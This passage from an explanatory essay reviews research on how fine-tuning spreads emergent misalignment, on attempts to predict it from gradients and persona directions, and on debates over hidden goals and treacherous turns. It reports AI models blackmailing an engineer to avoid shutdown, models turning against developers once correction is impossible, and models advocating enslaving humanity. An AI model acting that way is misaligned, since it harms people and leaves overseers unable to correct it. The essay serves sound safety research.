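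Li and colleagues also added random tokens to the end of the eight questions from the original study. The harmfulness of the answers to a single question then varied by more than 50 points on average. Distance barely predicted this variation, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting that direction requires fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers first, so developers can't use it to predict harmful answers before training.

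Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues faced the same limitation. They used a model's internal signals from before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in its later scores on individual questions, but they fitted these predictions to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

### Is this what a kernel would predict?

Li and colleagues don't derive their measure from a kernel, but the two are related. For the weights of a single layer, and ignoring the complication that text has many positions, the kernel between two inputs is

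K(x, x′) = [a(x) · a(x′)] × [b(x) · b(x′)],

where a(x) is the signal that enters the layer, and b(x) describes how the model's output depends on the signal that leaves it. Suppose that every fine-tuning example pushes the output in the same way, so that the second factor is always the same. The effect on a new prompt x is then proportional to the sum of a(x) · a(xᵢ) over the fine-tuning examples, which is the similarity between x and the average example, multiplied by the number of examples. Apart from the scaling, this is what Li and colleagues measured.

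If this inferred reading is right, their distance captures only one of a kernel's two factors. It can suggest where a change in behavior will spread, but not what the change will be. Secure and insecure code are responses to the same kind of prompt, so they would give similar distances even though only training on the insecure code makes a model harmful.

Reddy and colleagues tested something closer to the full kernel by comparing gradients. They took the original 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code, and measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from a fine-tuned model. They then calculated how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 50% would be chance.

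The insecure example scored higher 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model when the gradients came from the fine-tuned models, but 55% and 43% when they came from the same models before fine-tuning. A kernel measured in advance would have been almost useless for telling which of the two datasets was dangerous, probably because the kernel changed during fine-tuning, in which case the fixed-kernel theory does not apply. The measure was also unreliable across models. The insecure example scored higher only 25% of the time when Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients but took the harmful answers from Mistral.

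*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) presents evidence that an earlier warning is possible. It finds that the first gradient step of fine-tuning is already linked to broad misalignment, and that the link's strength depends on the intent behind the training examples. This conflicts with the result from Reddy and colleagues unless the difference comes from what each study measured. Reddy and colleagues compared gradients in the last few layers, while the other study concerns a small set of directions inside the model that it associates with personas, or characters the model can imitate.

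Gradients measured in advance were more useful for a less specific prediction. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public dataset of about 939,000 fine-tuning examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. The gradients came from a small model that had not been fine-tuned to misbehave. They then trained three other models on the remaining data and measured how often a standard attack made each one comply with a harmful request. For comparison, they instead removed the 20% that a language model judged least safe.

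| Model | All data | Least safe by content removed | Most similar gradients removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Selecting by gradient was therefore a better way to find examples that weaken safety than selecting by content. The advantage has a limit, since removing 40% of the data by gradient raised Llama's rate back to 39%. These models were trained on ordinary instruction data and became somewhat less safe. That change may be easier to predict than the one in models that were trained on insecure code and then advocated enslaving humanity.

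### Format, length and persona

The form of the training data can matter as much as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example by turning a question about whether supplements affect blood donation into a function that returns the same wrong answer. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. In every case, the code version caused less broad misalignment than the advice version, by 52.5% on average. This fits the distance account, since most of the test questions also ask for advice or opinions. A forecast based only on how harmful the examples are would not predict this difference.

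Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that answer length can also affect whether misalignment returns after further training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

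Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. They reproduced the basic effect, so their criticism applies mainly to claims about how easy it is to reverse and about its traces inside the model. They used one model and mainly one dataset. Even so, a developer who had seen only the first result would have wrongly predicted that a little safe training gives lasting protection.

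Studies disagree more sharply about whether different kinds of harmful data change the same thing in a model. If they do, a developer could watch for one internal change whatever the data. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets acquire nearly the same "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal signals that accompanies harmful answers. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but almost no similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

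They also removed directions from a model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Without intervention, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the direction found with insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated domains share a small set of persona directions that exist before fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the model's internal signals during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

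The two findings are compatible if the shared set contains several directions, because medical advice and insecure code could then use different ones. But Li and colleagues also argue that the model does not switch to an evil persona. When they prompted models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning and prompting therefore have different effects, but fine-tuning could still activate a persona more strongly on some prompts than on others.

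When the researchers in the persona study spread a fixed amount of harmful data over more domains, broad misalignment increased. This result may matter most to developers. Similarly, in Li and Webb's experiments with word patterns, more varied data made a model more likely to learn the general rule.

### Training for good behavior

Developers would like good behavior to spread as easily as harmful behavior does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this at Anthropic, which used fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its scores on the original ones but didn't reduce misalignment in separate audits.

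Other training data worked better. In one dataset, the model gives good advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Training on this dataset cut the model's misbehavior on the original test to about zero, even though the test has the model act for itself instead of advising someone. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail on this test. The earlier Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

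Distance from the training data can't fully explain these results. It correctly predicts that the direct training data, which were closest to the test, would improve the score. But it gives no reason to expect the advice data, which were less like the test, to work so well. One possible explanation is that a narrow rule, such as never blackmailing anyone in a story about a company, fits the direct training data but fits the advice data less well. The advice data cover more kinds of situations and include reasons. Varied data can remove a shortcut in the same way, but Anthropic's experiments don't test this explanation.

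The effect of fine-tuning also depends on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would therefore be incomplete, just as a forecast for a small network would be if it ignored the initial weights.

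OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and it didn't extend to more realistic conversations and tasks. Documents about aligned AI produced no substantial benefit in those realistic settings either. The two companies used different documents and later training, so these results don't show which of these explains the different outcomes.

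A few thousand examples of insecure code can change a model's behavior broadly, while some deliberate training for good behavior has only local effects. Differences in error size may partly explain this. In the fixed-kernel theory, the effects of harmful and good examples spread equally far, because reversing the errors only reverses the changes. But larger errors produce larger changes, and a model that already behaves well makes small errors on examples of good behavior, so they change it little. Consistent with this, Rao and colleagues saw smaller gradients during training on safe advice than on risky advice. Error size would not explain, however, why direct training on the dilemmas, where the models had behaved badly, failed to carry over to audits.

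### Simplicity and hidden goals

The most serious question about generalization is whether a model could behave well in training while pursuing a different goal. Such a model would behave well to avoid correction and might stop once developers could no longer correct it, a change researchers call a treacherous turn. Tests during training may not reveal that a model would do this, so both sides of the debate have argued from what training tends to favor.

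Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the case for concern. Almost any long-term goal gives a capable model a reason to behave well during training, because the model can no longer pursue that goal if developers correct it. The goal that developers intend is specific and may be complicated. If training favors simplicity, it can select the simplest of a huge number of long-term goals, and that goal may well be simpler than the intended one.

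Carlsmith himself doubts that the advantage is large. A capable model already has internal representations of many concepts, and pointing to one of a million takes only 20 bits, so the saving from a simpler goal would be tiny compared with the size of the model. A model with a hidden goal must also reason about when to behave well, and training may penalize that extra reasoning. Simplicity in this argument also means a short description, which is a poor guide to what networks learn easily. Parity, for example, has a short description but is hard for networks to learn.

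Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use spectral bias to argue the opposite. According to AISafety.info, an educational website, their argument is that networks should not learn a treacherous turn by default, because its abrupt change between training and deployment makes it a high-frequency behavior. In a 2024 essay, they also criticized the argument that hidden goals are likely because so many of them fit the training data. They wrote that the same reasoning would predict that networks memorize their training data and fail on everything else, since most functions that fit the data do that.

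Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that one should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Many more of these produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them correctly predicts that networks generalize. It does not settle whether a hidden goal is among the simple solutions.

The toy problem with two binary inputs illustrates Belrose and Pope's argument, although they don't use it. Let x₂ be the helpful action, and let x₁ be 1 when developers can correct the model and −1 when they can't. A model that is always helpful computes x₂, while one that turns on its developers when they can't correct it computes x₁x₂. In training x₁ is always 1, so both rules fit the data, and networks tend to learn the lower-degree one, x₂. On this account, a treacherous turn requires the model to use a distinction that its training never rewarded.

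The best reply is that a language model doesn't start from raw inputs. Here x₂ is the helpful action, and x₁ is 1 while developers can correct the model and −1 when they can't. Suppose pretraining has already given the model an internal signal z for the action that best serves some long-term goal. If that action is the helpful one while developers can correct the model and the opposite one when they can't, then z = x₁x₂. The hidden goal is then as simple as helpfulness, because each needs only one signal. If both signals are equally strong, the solution with the smallest weights relies on them equally. If z is three times as strong as x₂, 90% of the output during training comes from z. When x₁ becomes −1, the output is then −0.8x₂, and the model does nearly the opposite of what is helpful.

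In this example, the outcome depends on which signals a model has before fine-tuning and how strong they are. Belrose and Pope's side can argue that there is no reason to expect z to be strong, since computing it requires knowledge of the situation and some planning. The persona study gives the other side some support because it found that fine-tuning used directions already in the model, but a tendency to imitate harmful characters is different from a plan to deceive developers. The experiment with a trigger shows only that a model can learn to switch abruptly between good and bad behavior when its training data include both.

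A commenter on AISafety.info's article says it is unclear how to build high-level concepts from low-frequency parts, or how to tell whether the result has a low frequency. The commenter finds claims that goal-directed behavior has a short description about as vague. Until someone can measure the frequency or simplicity of a goal inside a real model, spectral bias can't be used to estimate how likely hidden goals are.
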